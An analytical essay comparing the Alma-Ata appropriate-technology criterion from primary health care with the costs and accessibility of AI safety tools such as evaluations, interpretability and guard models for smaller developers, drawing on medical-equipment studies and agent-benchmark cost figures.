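# Appropriate technology from Alma-Ata to AI: do costly safety tools leave smaller developers out?

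## The Alma-Ata criterion and the AI safety tools it is applied to

In public health, a technology is appropriate if it is scientifically sound, acceptable to the people who apply it and the people it serves, and maintainable with resources the community can afford. The idea entered international health policy in September 1978, at a conference on primary health care in Alma-Ata (now Almaty, Kazakhstan). Primary health care is essential care at people's first point of contact with the health system, open to everyone at a cost the community and the country can afford. The delegates objected that money and staff were going to a minority of patients, and critics of the period made the same objection to body scanners and large urban hospitals.

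Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a version of the same problem. They can test what a model can do, inspect its internal workings, or screen its inputs and outputs. Safety tooling is the software, data and methods for this work. Some of it is free and runs on an ordinary laptop, but some needs a great deal of computing power ("compute") and specialists who mostly work at the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A smaller developer, meaning an organisation that trains, adapts or deploys models without a frontier lab's money, compute or safety staff, may be unable to use these more demanding tools.

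### What the conference adopted

The World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF, the United Nations Children's Fund, organised the conference at the invitation of the Soviet government. Delegations from 134 governments attended, along with representatives of 67 United Nations bodies, specialised agencies and nongovernmental organisations. On 12 September 1978 the conference adopted the ten-article Declaration of Alma-Ata and 22 recommendations, both by acclamation. Both texts appear in the official record, WHO's *Primary Health Care* (1978).

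The same volume contains a third text, a joint report that the heads of WHO and UNICEF prepared as the working paper for the meeting. In Article IX of the Declaration, the delegates called it "a solid basis" for further work, but they did not adopt it. The fullest definitions of technology and accessibility come from this report. The demand that care and its tools be affordable has more authority because it also appears in the adopted texts.

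### Sound, acceptable and affordable

Article VI of the Declaration bases primary health care on "practical, scientifically sound and socially acceptable methods and technology". This care must reach every individual and family, with their full participation, at a cost that the community and the country "can afford to maintain". The word "maintain" extends the criterion to continuing costs, so a hospital that accepts a donated machine but cannot pay for spare parts does not meet it.

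In Recommendation 12, which deals directly with technology, the delegates asked governments, research institutions, nongovernmental organisations "and especially communities" to develop technologies that are sound, adapted to local needs and acceptable to the community. The people themselves should be able to maintain these technologies with resources that they and their country can afford. The recommendation therefore gives the users of a technology a part in developing it, whereas Article VI doesn't specify who should do so.

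In paragraph 72 of their joint report, WHO and UNICEF defined technology as a combination of methods, techniques and equipment, together with the people who use them, that can do much to solve a health problem. Under this definition, a vaccine refrigerator counts only along with somebody at the clinic who can run it. A technology is "appropriate" if it is scientifically sound and acceptable both to those who apply it and to those for whom they use it. The agencies also preferred technology that suits the local culture, can be adapted, and is simple enough for community health workers, many of whom would have only a short training. They recommended starting with the problem and then looking for a technology, or developing one if none existed.

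Paragraph 72 does not mention cost; the affordability test comes from Article VI, Recommendation 12 and the joint report's account of financial accessibility. Later definitions combine these requirements. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Use of appropriate healthcare technologies*, quote one that covers validity, local fit, acceptability to both groups, and maintenance "with resources the community or country can afford". The phrase "accessible, affordable, feasible", often used in place of the criterion today, is a later summary, not the 1978 wording.

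Researchers can measure how acceptable a technology is to health workers and to patients, and the two groups may disagree. Ren and colleagues surveyed both groups in five counties of Zhejiang province, in eastern China, where the health ministry was promoting a list of appropriate technologies. Of the 822 health workers who gave usable answers, about 90 per cent thought the technologies meaningful for rural patients, but only 69 per cent thought them mature and about a quarter reported difficulty in using them. Only 23 per cent wanted the technologies they were delivering scaled up, while 73 per cent recommended limited use. Among 693 patients, 71.6 per cent were satisfied or very satisfied. This figure is probably too high, because the health workers themselves invited the patients to take part and the survey left out anyone who had not used the technologies. The workers' doubts are harder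 to dismiss because all of them had received training.

WHO and UNICEF rejected the reading of the criterion as a preference for whatever costs least, warning of misguided support from people who took primary health care to mean "the cheapest form of medical care for the poor". *Appropriate Technology for Health*, an unsigned and undated description of the WHO programme of that name, also allows that the first development of a technology may call for advanced scientific skills, even though the finished product has to fit local money, staff and technical resources. Vaccines, for example, take years of laboratory work to develop, but a nurse can give one in a few minutes.

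### Four kinds of accessibility

Health planners in the 1970s often measured coverage by figures such as hospital beds or doctors per unit of population. WHO and UNICEF thought these figures misleading, because they show that a service exists but not whether anybody uses it, or uses it correctly. In paragraphs 68 and 69 of their joint report, they asked instead for a continuing, organised supply of care within easy reach of the whole community, and they distinguished four senses of "reach". The examples below do not come from the joint report.

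- Geographical accessibility means that people find the distance, the travel time and the means of transport acceptable. A clinic a day's walk from the village does not have it.
- Financial accessibility means that the community and the country can afford the services, whatever the method of payment. A clinic in the next street lacks it if patients cannot pay the fee and nobody else will.
- Cultural accessibility means that the technical and managerial methods are in keeping with local cultural patterns. A maternity ward with only male doctors may stand empty in a district where women will not see one.
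- Functional accessibility means that the right kind of care is available on a continuing basis to those who need it, from the health team required to deliver it. A health post with vaccine in the refrigerator and no nurse to inject it falls short.

The agencies set no thresholds. Each society was to define its own criteria for measuring accessibility at each stage of its development, so two countries could assess the same clinic under the same four headings and reach different conclusions.

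The four definitions also concern care rather than technology, so applying them to safety tools takes some adjustment. Distance hardly matters for software that a developer can download, although it may matter for hardware and hiring. Financial accessibility applies almost unchanged. Cultural accessibility would cover, for instance, whether a test works in the language of a model's users. Functional accessibility may be the most demanding of the four for a small company, because it requires staff and continuity as well as the tool. The complaint about ratios also applies, because a count of public code repositories shows that tools exist but is weak evidence of how many developers can use them.

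### The place of the hospital

WHO and UNICEF still saw a place for hospitals and advanced equipment. They described primary health care as the hub of a health system whose other levels would take the harder cases. Under paragraph 86 of their joint report, referral facilities have more highly trained staff and handle a progressively wider range of specialised interventions, which require "more sophisticated technology than can be provided at the community level". Elsewhere in the report, the agencies acknowledged that some valid and useful knowledge is too complex or costly for routine use in primary care, but said that people should still benefit from it through the higher levels.

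In return, district hospitals were to train, guide and supervise community health workers and help supply them with drugs and equipment. Referral was to run in both directions, so hospitals should keep patients as briefly as possible, then send them home with clear information on the findings and the care they still needed. The test of appropriateness also applied to the higher levels, especially the health centres and district hospitals nearest the community. As Ren and colleagues describe it, China's programme followed a similar pattern, with different technologies for county, township and village facilities.

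Under the referral principle, a costly safety tool may still be appropriate for a small developer that cannot run it, provided that a better-equipped body runs it on the developer's behalf and returns results the developer can use. Judging the tool only by whether the developer owns the equipment would be too harsh by the 1978 standard.

### Earlier uses of the idea in AI

No published work appears to have applied the Alma-Ata criterion to AI safety tools, so this comparison has no critical literature of its own to draw on. Two related works cover AI systems themselves but not the tools for checking them. *Appropriate Technology for the Digital Age* (2025) applies the idea of appropriate technology to AI in general. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) comes from engineering and sets out a method for building AI systems that combine low cost, low resource use and high quality, without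 trading one against another. The method begins by asking whether a system's stated requirements are necessary and sufficient, and only then looks for the least costly way to meet them, with a safety margin. This resembles the advice in paragraph 72 to start from the problem.

### The tools

Demand for AI safety tools comes partly from a shortage of evidence about AI risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which drew on guidance from more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems gain capabilities quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Developers and governments rely heavily on safety tools to try to produce that evidence, or to limit harm in the meantime. Four types of tools matter most for the comparison with health care.

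An **evaluation** is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Frontier labs run evaluations on their own models, and government institutes, independent testing organisations and developers of any size run them too. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, develops a free evaluation framework called *Inspect* with Meridian Labs. An evaluation in Inspect has three parts: a dataset of questions with target answers, a "solver" that obtains the model's response to each question, and a "scorer" that marks the responses. The scorer may compare text or use a model to judge whether the response matches the target. Inspect comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Users can run them on a commercial model, which requires only a paid account and an access key, or on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

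Small choices in this design affect whether the result is scientifically sound. When Inspect uses a model to mark answers, it defaults to the model being tested, though the user can choose a different one. A developer whose own model is weak would presumably want a stronger marker, and would then pay another company for every answer marked.

An **agent evaluation** gives the model a task that takes many steps and the use of tools. In one example published by the AI Security Institute, the model works inside an isolated Linux machine and has to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag", by running commands. It reasons, issues a command, reads the result and repeats, up to a limit of 30 messages. The software around the model that lets it act is called a scaffold, and one complete attempt at a task is called a rollout. Much the same bodies run agent evaluations as run simpler tests, but agent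 evaluations need more compute, a more secure place to execute unvetted code, and more engineers to maintain the system.

Agent evaluations need more compute because each task takes many model calls. Take two hypothetical evaluations. A test of 500 questions needs 500 model calls, or 1,000 if a model also marks the responses. An agent evaluation with 100 tasks, five rollouts of each and 30 steps per rollout needs 15,000 calls. The later steps in a rollout usually take the most compute because the model has to process much of the earlier text again. Even at the same price per call, the agent evaluation would cost many times more.

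By the AI Security Institute's own account, free software is not enough to test frontier AI at scale. Its *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* says that such testing requires a safe place to execute untrusted code, a system for controlling and auditing the queries that researchers send to outside models, compute for hosting models in-house, and working practices that tie these together. Much of this, it says, is rarely documented, and every team that attempts serious evaluation develops it from scratch, which the playbook is meant to help others avoid. Apollo Research, a specialist evaluation organisation, dropped its own internal framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, citing features that "would take us months to build ourselves". The institute is promoting its own product here, and Apollo Research has expert staff that most small developers lack. Still, the 1978 definition of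 technology includes the people who use the equipment, so Inspect on its own is only equipment. It becomes a technology at a company that has someone who can choose a test, run it safely and interpret the score.

**Interpretability** is the study of a model's internal workings to explain its behaviour. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train to represent a model's internal activity as a few active features that people can try to interpret. Frontier labs study their own models, and academic and independent researchers study open-weight ones. Both groups need the model's parameters (its weights), the compute to run it while recording its internal activity, and people experienced enough to tell a correct explanation from one that only seems plausible.

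Access is the first obstacle. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, a tester can send queries and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access opens the whole system and lets the tester retrain it on new examples. The paper found that, as of January 2026, frontier labs often limited outside evaluators to black-box access and gave them days rather than weeks to work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise calls grey- and white-box access for third parties "currently highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion. Interpretability requires at least some access beyond the black-box level. If the owner of a closed model refuses that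 access, money and skill cannot make up for it. Open-weight models remove this obstacle, leaving only the need for compute and expertise.

A **guard model** is a separate model that screens user requests, another model's replies, or both for harmful content. Whoever serves the main model to the public usually runs the guard, and the surrounding software blocks or flags anything the guard classes as harmful. The guard works on text alone, so it requires no access to the main model's internals. It needs compute for every message it screens, and somebody has to decide what counts as harmful, how strict to be, and whether the guard works well enough in the languages users write in.

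Guard models can interfere with evaluations. Charnock and colleagues point out that safeguards on a released model may hide what the underlying model can do, so evaluators ask for versions with the screening switched off. A small company that tests a commercial service from outside generally measures the model and its safeguards together. The result may be what the company wants to know about its own product, but it is weak evidence about the underlying model.

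### Three kinds of smaller developer

"Smaller developer" covers organisations in very different positions, and a tool that suits one may be useless to another. No established classification seems to exist for this purpose, but a division by what the developer holds is a natural one. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) does something similar for people investigating an AI system after an incident. The owner of a model holds its weights, its training data and the pipeline that produced it. A business that deploys somebody else's model holds logs, prompts, connected documents and records of the tools an agent used, but neither the weights nor the training data. (That paper calls the second position "grey-box", although it includes no view of the model's internals, so the word means something different there than it does for Charnock and colleagues.)

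Some smaller developers train their own model, perhaps for one language or one profession. They have full access to the model, so they can in principle use every type of safety tool. They must also do all the safety work themselves, because no upstream developer has tested the model. They need evaluations suited to the model's purpose, which may not exist in their language, and a guard model if the public will use the system. They run short of compute and staff for this work because training has already used much of both.

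Other developers adapt an open-weight model by training it further on their own data. They have the weights, so they could use interpretability tools, but they often know little about the data and methods behind the original model. They particularly need to find out what the adaptation has changed. The original developer's published test results describe the model before the further training, which can unintentionally weaken safety behaviour. These developers therefore have to repeat tests that somebody else has already paid for. If they host the model themselves, they also have to supply their own guard model.

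The remaining group builds on a hosted model, which a larger company runs and rents out by the query. This group and those who adapt open-weight models are both downstream developers, meaning that they build on a model someone else trained. Developers using hosted models have the lowest start-up costs, and the provider's own safeguards usually come with the service. They have to test the product they have made, including its instructions, documents and tools, so even a very small firm may need to run an agent evaluation. They cannot use interpretability tools unless the provider allows it, and sometimes they cannot reliably repeat their own tests. Charnock and colleagues note that independent replication depends on stable access to the same model after newer versions have replaced it, and that limits on the rate of queries can leave a tester with too few results for statistical significance.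 They were writing about evaluators of frontier models, but a small firm renting the same models is subject to the provider's decisions on both points and has less standing to ask for an exception.

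## Health care evidence: body scanners, urban hospitals and what reached poorer communities

The comparison between safety tools and medical equipment begins with an objection to body scanners. The word "scanner" does not appear in the Declaration of Alma-Ata. The historian Marcos Cueto (2004) used the example about 25 years after the conference to explain what supporters of primary health care had opposed. He groups several complaints about machines and hospitals, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

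### Where the scanner criticism comes from

Cueto finds three ideas running through the Declaration: appropriate technology, opposition to medical elitism, and health as a means to social and economic development. He describes a criticism of "disease-oriented technology", meaning equipment that was too sophisticated, too expensive or irrelevant to the common needs of the poor. His examples are body scanners and heart-lung machines, which take over the work of the heart and lungs during open-heart surgery. He cites "Health—A Demystification of Medical Technology" for the phrase, a 1975 article in *The Lancet* by Halfdan Mahler, the Danish doctor who was Director-General of WHO from 1973 to 1988. The two examples may be Cueto's own, so it is safer to credit Mahler only with the general criticism.

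Mahler made similar complaints elsewhere. According to *Visualising Primary Health Care*, he asked a 1974 meeting of WHO's regional advisers for ideas that needed neither highly sophisticated methods nor tremendous resources. In a speech to the World Health Assembly four years later, he compared health technology to the spell that the sorcerer's apprentice starts and cannot stop, meaning that society had lost control of it. WHO's description of its programme, *Appropriate Technology for Health*, likewise blames an easy assumption that imported technology would solve poor countries' problems, and adds that health workers in remote areas lacked simple, cheap materials designed for local conditions.

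Much of this went back to India, where Mahler worked on tuberculosis for a large part of the 1950s. *Negotiating social medicine in a postcolonial context* (Brimnes, 2023) quotes a report in which Mahler complained that doctors thought it far more important to remove an inflamed appendix among "the privileged 2 to 3 per cent" than to give 10,000 vaccinations in the countryside. Hospital treatment for everyone was impossible in any case, because in the 1940s India had an estimated 2.5 million infectious cases of tuberculosis, 6,000 beds for them and fewer than a hundred specialists.

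Mahler was not against technology as such. The campaign he supervised from 1951 to 1955 delivered a single product, the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis, with financial and technical help from WHO and UNICEF. Before Mahler arrived, A. V. Raman, a retired sanitary engineer in Madras, had attacked the campaign as a technological fix that would not solve India's real health problems. Raman wanted better food and living conditions to come first. In his final report, Mahler conceded that nobody had established the effect of BCG "beyond doubt". He liked that trained auxiliaries could carry out the campaign in villages, and he thought they did the job more conscientiously than the doctors. Brimnes warns against linking these reports too directly to Mahler's policies two decades later, but the preference for simple techniques and less specialised staff appears in both.

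The criticism of scanners combines three claims: that they are irrelevant to common needs, that they benefit an urban minority, and that they absorb scarce money and staff. In Cueto's account, critics made the first claim about the scanners, which they also called too expensive. They made the other two about urban hospitals, which they also accused of promoting a dependent consumer culture. The distinction matters because a hospital may take up much of a country's health budget even if its scanner accounts for only a small part of that.

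### Common needs

In 1975, WHO and UNICEF said the main causes of illness in developing countries were malnutrition, respiratory and diarrhoeal diseases, and diseases carried by insects and other animals, such as malaria. A body scanner does little for most patients with these conditions, and a heart-lung machine does nothing. India in the 1940s was an extreme case. Life expectancy at birth was 32 years, 182 of every 1,000 infants died, and officials registered more than half of all deaths as "fevers", which mostly meant malaria.

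Some economists doubted that even ordinary clinics made much difference. In a draft paper for the World Bank, *A Health Policy For Developing Countries*, Sharpston (1975) suggested that "modern" personal health services might be of very limited importance in many developing countries, and that broader living conditions explained more about people's health. If so, the objection to scanners was a small part of a larger objection to spending on medicine before food, water and housing.

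The charge of irrelevance was therefore strong in the 1970s as an argument about what to buy first, but it is weaker as an argument about the equipment itself. A scanner matters greatly to a patient with a head injury, even in a district where such patients are rare, and the WHO and UNICEF plan included referral hospitals for them. Needs also change, and Perry, Byass and colleagues (2018), in *An extension of the Alma-Ata vision for primary health care*, expect chronic diseases to become the main burden worldwide. They also object to choosing services only by their effect on deaths and serious disability. People with a broken wrist, a toothache or a urinary infection will look for treatment even though these conditions seldom kill, and a health service that offers them nothing leaves out much of what its patients come for.

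### Who the hospitals served

Many writers on health services agreed that an urban minority got most of the benefit. Rifkin and Walt (1986), in *Why Health Improves*, describe increasingly expensive technical care that went mainly to rich and middle-income people in cities, while the rural poor had no access to services. Countries also spent heavily on training medical staff who then served paying patients, often in industrial countries. Druetz (2018), in *Integrated primary health care in low- and middle-income countries*, traces the pattern to the colonial era, when health systems served the urban elite and, to some extent, the workers of large companies. Cueto writes that most Latin American physicians had trained in medical schools that resembled US universities. They worked in hospitals, lived in cities and earned well by local standards, and few would consider moving to a village or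 a shantytown.

These accounts agree, but they are descriptions rather than measurements, and none of them counts scanners. Mahler's "2 to 3 per cent" reads like a figure of speech in an angry report. In the speech *Medical devices*, a later WHO Director-General said the benefits of devices were "so unevenly distributed" that the speaker wondered whether any other area showed the gap between wealthy and developing countries so clearly. That speech compares countries, but the complaint of the 1970s was also about differences between city and countryside within one country. A national average would not show those differences, because a scanner in the capital raises the average even if nobody in the villages can reach it.

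The urban bias is therefore well documented for hospitals and doctors, but only probable for scanners. It is reasonable to infer because a machine that needs steady electricity and specialist staff will usually go where a hospital already has both.

### Money, staff and machines out of service

The World Bank shared the worry about cost. Kanazawa (2020), in *Disease in a Debt Crisis*, found that the Bank had cautioned against expensive, technology-heavy specialist care in its first health policy paper in 1975. In 1980, its executive directors agreed to favour low-cost technologies "in place of sophisticated hospitals and equipment". The Bank's health experts had misgivings about Mahler's programme and came to think that WHO was making promises it could not keep, so loyalty to WHO alone does not explain their agreement about cost.

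Governments in poorer countries also wanted the hospital-based system that critics had often described as a transplant from rich countries. In 1981, Mahler commissioned Lee Howard, a former health director of the US Agency for International Development, to study aid for health. Howard interviewed donors and found that their spending depended heavily on what recipients preferred. Governments that had declared health a priority in international meetings usually then requested money for institutional medicine, or for health projects that would help other sectors such as agriculture. Most had not substantially changed their national health plans either. Recipient governments therefore share responsibility with donors and manufacturers for the spending on hospitals.

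None of this shows what share of a national health budget went to hospitals or scanners, which would be the most direct test of the claim. Studies of equipment offer indirect evidence, because the money, space and training devoted to a machine are wasted if nobody can keep it running. In 2007, the World Health Assembly expressed concern about such waste, including investment in devices that did not meet high-priority needs, did not suit the existing infrastructure or were used incorrectly.

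The most quoted figure is that about 40 per cent of medical equipment in developing countries is out of service. Medical Xpress (2012) gives this figure in a report on an expert commission on health technology, and puts the share in high-income countries at less than 1 per cent. Peter Howitt of Imperial College London, one of the commissioners, explained that companies in rich countries design most equipment for places with high health spending, reliable energy and many trained staff. In WGBH's *Rage Against the Busted Medical Machines* (2016), a doctor describes hospitals in Sierra Leone, Liberia and Nigeria full of broken machines, some still labelled with the name of the charity that gave them. The doctor adds that most of these hospitals had no up-to-date inventory.

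That warning applies to the 40 per cent figure, which rests on hospital inventories. The largest collection covers 112,040 pieces of equipment in sixteen countries, most of them developing, between 1986 and 2010. About 38 per cent was out of service. National rates ranged from under 1 per cent in Costa Rica to 47 per cent in Venezuela. Some earlier writers had claimed that up to 96 per cent was broken, but no inventory came close to that. The true rate could still be higher, because hospitals reported on themselves and may have left broken machines off the list. The main causes were lack of training, poor equipment management and weak infrastructure, including missing spare parts and supplies.

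Advanced equipment did not stand out for its failure rate, which is surprising given the criticism of scanners. X-ray machines had the highest rate, at 47 per cent, but anaesthesia machines, which are also complex, had the lowest, at 32 per cent. Simple and advanced equipment differ more in the effect of a failure. Suppose a donor sends a hospital 100 blood-pressure cuffs and one X-ray machine, and each item has a 40 per cent chance of failing. The hospital would still have about 60 working cuffs, but it would face a 40 per cent chance of having no working X-ray machine.

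Many broken medical machines need only modest repairs. Malkin and Keane (2010), in *Evidence-based approach to the maintenance of laboratory and medical equipment*, examined 2,529 out-of-service items from 60 hospitals in 11 countries. Engineers and engineering students repaired 72 per cent of them with locally available materials. A quarter of the documented repairs required only installation or user training, and most of the others involved plumbing, wiring, mechanical parts or power supply. A worker with 107 basic skills, far fewer than a trained technician has, could have put 66 per cent of the items back into service. Malkin and Keane concluded that hospitals should first train people in these skills.

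*Problems with systems of medical equipment provision* (Emmerling, Dahinten and Malkin, 2018) surveyed 3,421 pieces of equipment in 64 hospitals in Honduras, Rwanda and Cambodia. Hospital technicians, by contrast, named access to spare parts, accessories and consumables as the largest barrier. Both findings can be true, because a visiting engineer may be able to improvise a part that a hospital technician would have to order, while skill cannot replace a chemical reagent that has run out. Technicians may also blame missing parts for faults they have not been able to diagnose.

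The survey by Emmerling and colleagues also compared how the hospitals had acquired their equipment. In the first year, donated items were more likely to be out of service than purchased and loaned items combined, presumably because hospitals look harder at equipment before they buy or borrow it. After five to six years, purchased equipment did worse than donated equipment. Loaned equipment had the highest in-service rates, and the researchers suggested leasing as a better arrangement than donation or sale. Service contracts made no significant difference overall, but they did for high-complexity equipment. This is the clearest sign in these studies that complexity brings a continuing cost, because hospitals can often look after simple devices themselves but have to pay someone to maintain advanced ones.

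Some low-income countries receive 80 per cent of their medical devices as donations, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Access to Medical Devices in Low-Income Countries*. WGBH makes the broader claim that this percentage applies to developing countries as a whole. A hospital pays nothing to acquire a donated device, but the device may come without a service contract, and the hospital has to dispose of it when it fails.

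In 2009 the charity Engineering World Health began training hospital technicians in Rwanda, according to Scientific American. The technicians had previously handled only electrical and plumbing problems, and most did not know the names of the medical equipment. When a machine broke, the hospital would ask another organisation for a new one. Malkin and his colleagues reported that out-of-service equipment fell by almost half after the training. Malkin also worked on both of the repair studies, so much of this evidence comes from one group of researchers who firmly believe that training works. Even so, it is consistent with the inventories, in which lack of training was one of the main causes of failure.

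The equipment studies show that hospitals in poorer countries waste a good deal of equipment, both advanced and simple, and that much of the waste comes from a lack of people and supplies. They do not establish the critics' broader claim that scanners took money from village clinics.

### The dispute over selective primary health care

Health planners who rejected expensive hospitals still had to choose what to provide instead. In 1979, the year after Alma-Ata, the Rockefeller Foundation held a small conference at Bellagio in Italy, with the heads of the World Bank and other large agencies among its organisers. The discussion started from a paper by Julia Walsh and Kenneth Warren, who considered the Alma-Ata programme too ambitious for the money available. They proposed selective primary health care, a short list of cheap, measurable interventions against the main diseases. Planners would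 choose the diseases by how common each one was, how much illness and death it caused, and how feasible it was to control, given the effectiveness and cost of the available methods. Walsh and Warren called this an "interim" strategy and did not openly criticise the Declaration.

The list soon shrank to four items, known by their initials as GOBI:

- Growth monitoring meant weighing infants regularly to identify those who were not growing as they should.
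- Oral rehydration replaced the fluid that children lose through diarrhoea, with a solution that came in ready-made packets.
- Breastfeeding meant giving infants breast milk alone for their first six months.
- Immunisation meant vaccination, especially in early childhood.

Some agencies later added food supplements, female literacy and family planning to the programme. It was meant to target the main causes of death, but it still left out acute respiratory infections, a major cause of infant death. They were left out because they were thought to need antibiotics, which health workers without medical qualifications were not allowed to give in many of the affected countries.

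James Grant, who became head of UNICEF in 1980, adopted the approach. He believed that agencies had to do their best with finite resources and short-lived political opportunities, and GOBI gave them targets they could measure within a few years. Supporters of the original, comprehensive version found it harder to show progress. WHO did publish some targets, such as an infant mortality rate below 50 per 1,000 and at least 20 essential drugs in every local health unit, but most supporters avoided these indicators, arguing that they were unreliable and hid inequality within poor countries. This was a fair objection to averages, but it left finance ministers with little evidence for judging the programme. The comprehensive programme also had no clear source of funds, and estimates of its cost varied so widely that a 1986 study took the range as a sign of how little anybody knew.

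Kenneth Newell, who had directed WHO's work on strengthening health services and helped to design primary health care, rejected the selective version. He called it "a threat" that "can be thought of as a counter-revolution", and said it attracted professionals, funding agencies and governments looking for short-term goals. Rifkin and Walt collected the arguments of other critics. Oscar Gish thought that Walsh and Warren had ignored the existing health services that would have to deliver any intervention. Peter Berman thought they had applied a simple costing method to problems too complicated for it. Debabar Banerji objected that experts would plan the programmes from above, that people with diseases outside the list would get no help, and that the scientific basis was fragile.

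Rifkin and Walt thought the two approaches irreconcilable because they differed on who controlled the work and how long people were prepared to wait for results. Under selective care, medical professionals chose the interventions and communities were expected to accept them. Comprehensive care was supposed to let communities set their own priorities, which takes longer and does not produce a standard package that planners can repeat elsewhere. Others saw the selective programme as a complement to the Declaration, and a district could presumably run a vaccination campaign while it built up local clinics. In practice, the conflict was greater because both approaches needed the same donors. According to Cueto, many Latin American health ministries created an underfunded primary health care programme and concentrated on one or two of the GOBI items.

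The items on the list were also less simple than they looked. Growth monitoring required mothers, many of whom could not read, to use charts, and the scales were often faulty. Campaigners for breastfeeding faced an infant formula industry with estimated sales of $2 billion in 1979, half of them in the Third World. Critics saw oral rehydration as a stopgap in places without safe water or sewers, where the child would soon have diarrhoea again. That seems to me a poor reason to withhold the packets, since a child who survives one bout has gained something even if the water stays dirty.

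Both versions also drew the complaint that simple technology meant poor care for the poor. Left-wing scholars in Latin America joked that "primary" really meant "primitive", and suspected the programme of being a means of social control. Many doctors disliked it because they saw it as anti-intellectual and feared for their own standing. The argument was older than Alma-Ata. In 1946, the Bhore Committee, a government committee planning India's future health services, recommended training only one kind of doctor, with a five-year university degree, so that every patient would eventually have a fully trained doctor. This meant abolishing a shorter qualification that two-thirds of the country's doctors held. Six members dissented and argued that a country so short of doctors, above all in rural areas, should produce as many as possible as fast as possible, with three and a half years of training.

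Evidence from Burkina Faso suggests that cheap, simple tools can also fail when the health system is weak. Druetz studied a national malaria programme that began in 2010 and relied on bed nets and on village health workers who gave out medicine. Many of these workers could not read the pamphlets meant to refresh their training, and some small children received adult doses because the packets had similar colours. In the district of Kaya, more than 80 nongovernmental organisations were working on malaria. Some told people with a fever to go to the health centre, while others sent them to the village worker. Several health workers could not remember which organisations had recruited them. Druetz interviewed people in only this district, including 17 health workers and 31 caregivers. Organisations favoured Kaya because it was near the capital and had good roads, so the crowding was probably worse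 there than elsewhere, but the confusion over doses could happen anywhere that health workers get little training.

### Colombia's vaccination figures

Vaccination is the best-known success of a cheap, standard technology. In 1975, 9 per cent of Colombian children under one had received DPT, a combined vaccine against diphtheria, pertussis (whooping cough) and tetanus. Coverage reached 75 per cent in 1989 and 87 per cent in 1990. From 1984, the government ran immunisation as a national crusade, helped by hundreds of teachers, priests, police officers, journalists and Red Cross volunteers.

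The figures, which Cueto takes from a later study of health in Latin America, show that a middle-income country with serious violence and poverty could vaccinate most of its infants within 15 years, but not that selective primary health care was responsible. WHO had started its Expanded Programme on Immunization in 1974, five years before the Bellagio conference, and there is no figure between 1975 and 1989 to show how much of the rise came before the 1984 crusade. Infant mortality also fell, but so many other things affect it that the vaccine's share of the decline is unknown. The national average also does not show which infants were not vaccinated, and they may well have been the poorest.

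Along with the vaccine, immunisation programmes of the period introduced refrigerated transport and storage, better sterilisation, national vaccination days and systems for tracking disease. Because a large organisation handled the difficult parts, the vaccine was cheap for families and simple for nurses to give.

### X-ray machines and ultrasound

Equipment that is too advanced for a poor community at one time may suit it later. Ultrasound imaging began as expensive hospital equipment, but Perry and colleagues now consider basic ultrasound and X-ray appropriate for a primary health care centre, along with a small laboratory and an operating room, as long as the centre has the staff and support to use them. They explain this mainly by technical progress and cost. Some of the diagnostic equipment that a health centre can now afford would have counted as advanced 20 years earlier, and some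 of today's advanced equipment may be cheap enough in another 20. They add that what counts as "low-cost" varies from place to place.

Price is probably only part of the explanation. A portable ultrasound machine can run on a battery and gives off no X-rays, so a clinic can use it during a power cut and without a shielded room. That removes two of the obstacles on Howitt's list, high spending and the need for reliable energy, but not the need for trained staff to position the probe and interpret the picture. Perry and colleagues are recommending ultrasound rather than reporting how many clinics have it, and they say many health centres in low-income countries still lack basic laboratory and diagnostic services.

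The history of X-ray machines suggests that recommendations can take effect slowly. A British committee under Lord Dawson of Penn proposed X-ray machines for primary health centres in 1920. In hospital inventories compiled between 1986 and 2010, nearly half of the machines were out of service.

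## Cost accounts: what it takes to evaluate a model

None of the hospital studies calculated how much of a national health budget went to scanners. Researchers who test AI models have recorded their costs more carefully, and some have published the cost of a single attempt at one task. Their figures give a fair idea of whether a smaller developer could afford the same tests.

Many of the prices come from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a Hugging Face community article from the EvalEval Coalition, which encourages evaluators to share their results. The article deals mainly with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. Most of these benchmarks measure what a model can do rather than whether it is safe, so their prices are only an indirect guide to the cost of safety testing.

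### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest evaluation bills. To test many agents under the same conditions, the researchers ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks in coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 rollouts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each, which comes to about $494 for each of the 81 pairs of model and benchmark.

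A single run usually costs less than that, because many pairs were run more than once, with different scaffolds or settings. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, later counted 242 runs costing roughly $46,000 in total, or $190 each. Ndzomga is one of the leaderboard's authors and was adding up the leaderboard's own records, so the agreement between the two totals is not much of a check, although Hugging Face calls the later count an independent reproduction.

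Costs also vary very widely around these averages. The table shows the cost of running one agent on every task in a benchmark, with medians from Ndzomga and ranges from Hugging Face.

| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | Tasks | Median cost | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Deal with airline customers' requests | 50 | $22 | $0.31 to $180 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduce the results of published research | 45 | $66 | $2 to $510 |
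| SciCode | Write scientific algorithms | 65 | $67 | $0.12 to $625 |
| GAIA | Answer complex questions with the help of web search | 165 | $140 | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fix reported faults in software | 50 | $163 | $4 to $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | Carry out tasks on websites | 300 | $276 | $5 to $1,610 |

At the median prices, running one agent through all six tests would cost about $730. A small company could probably afford that, but it would struggle to pay the prices at the top of the range. Kapoor and colleagues themselves had to skip testing Claude Opus 4.1, an expensive Anthropic model, on Online Mind2Web because they estimated it would cost about $20,000.

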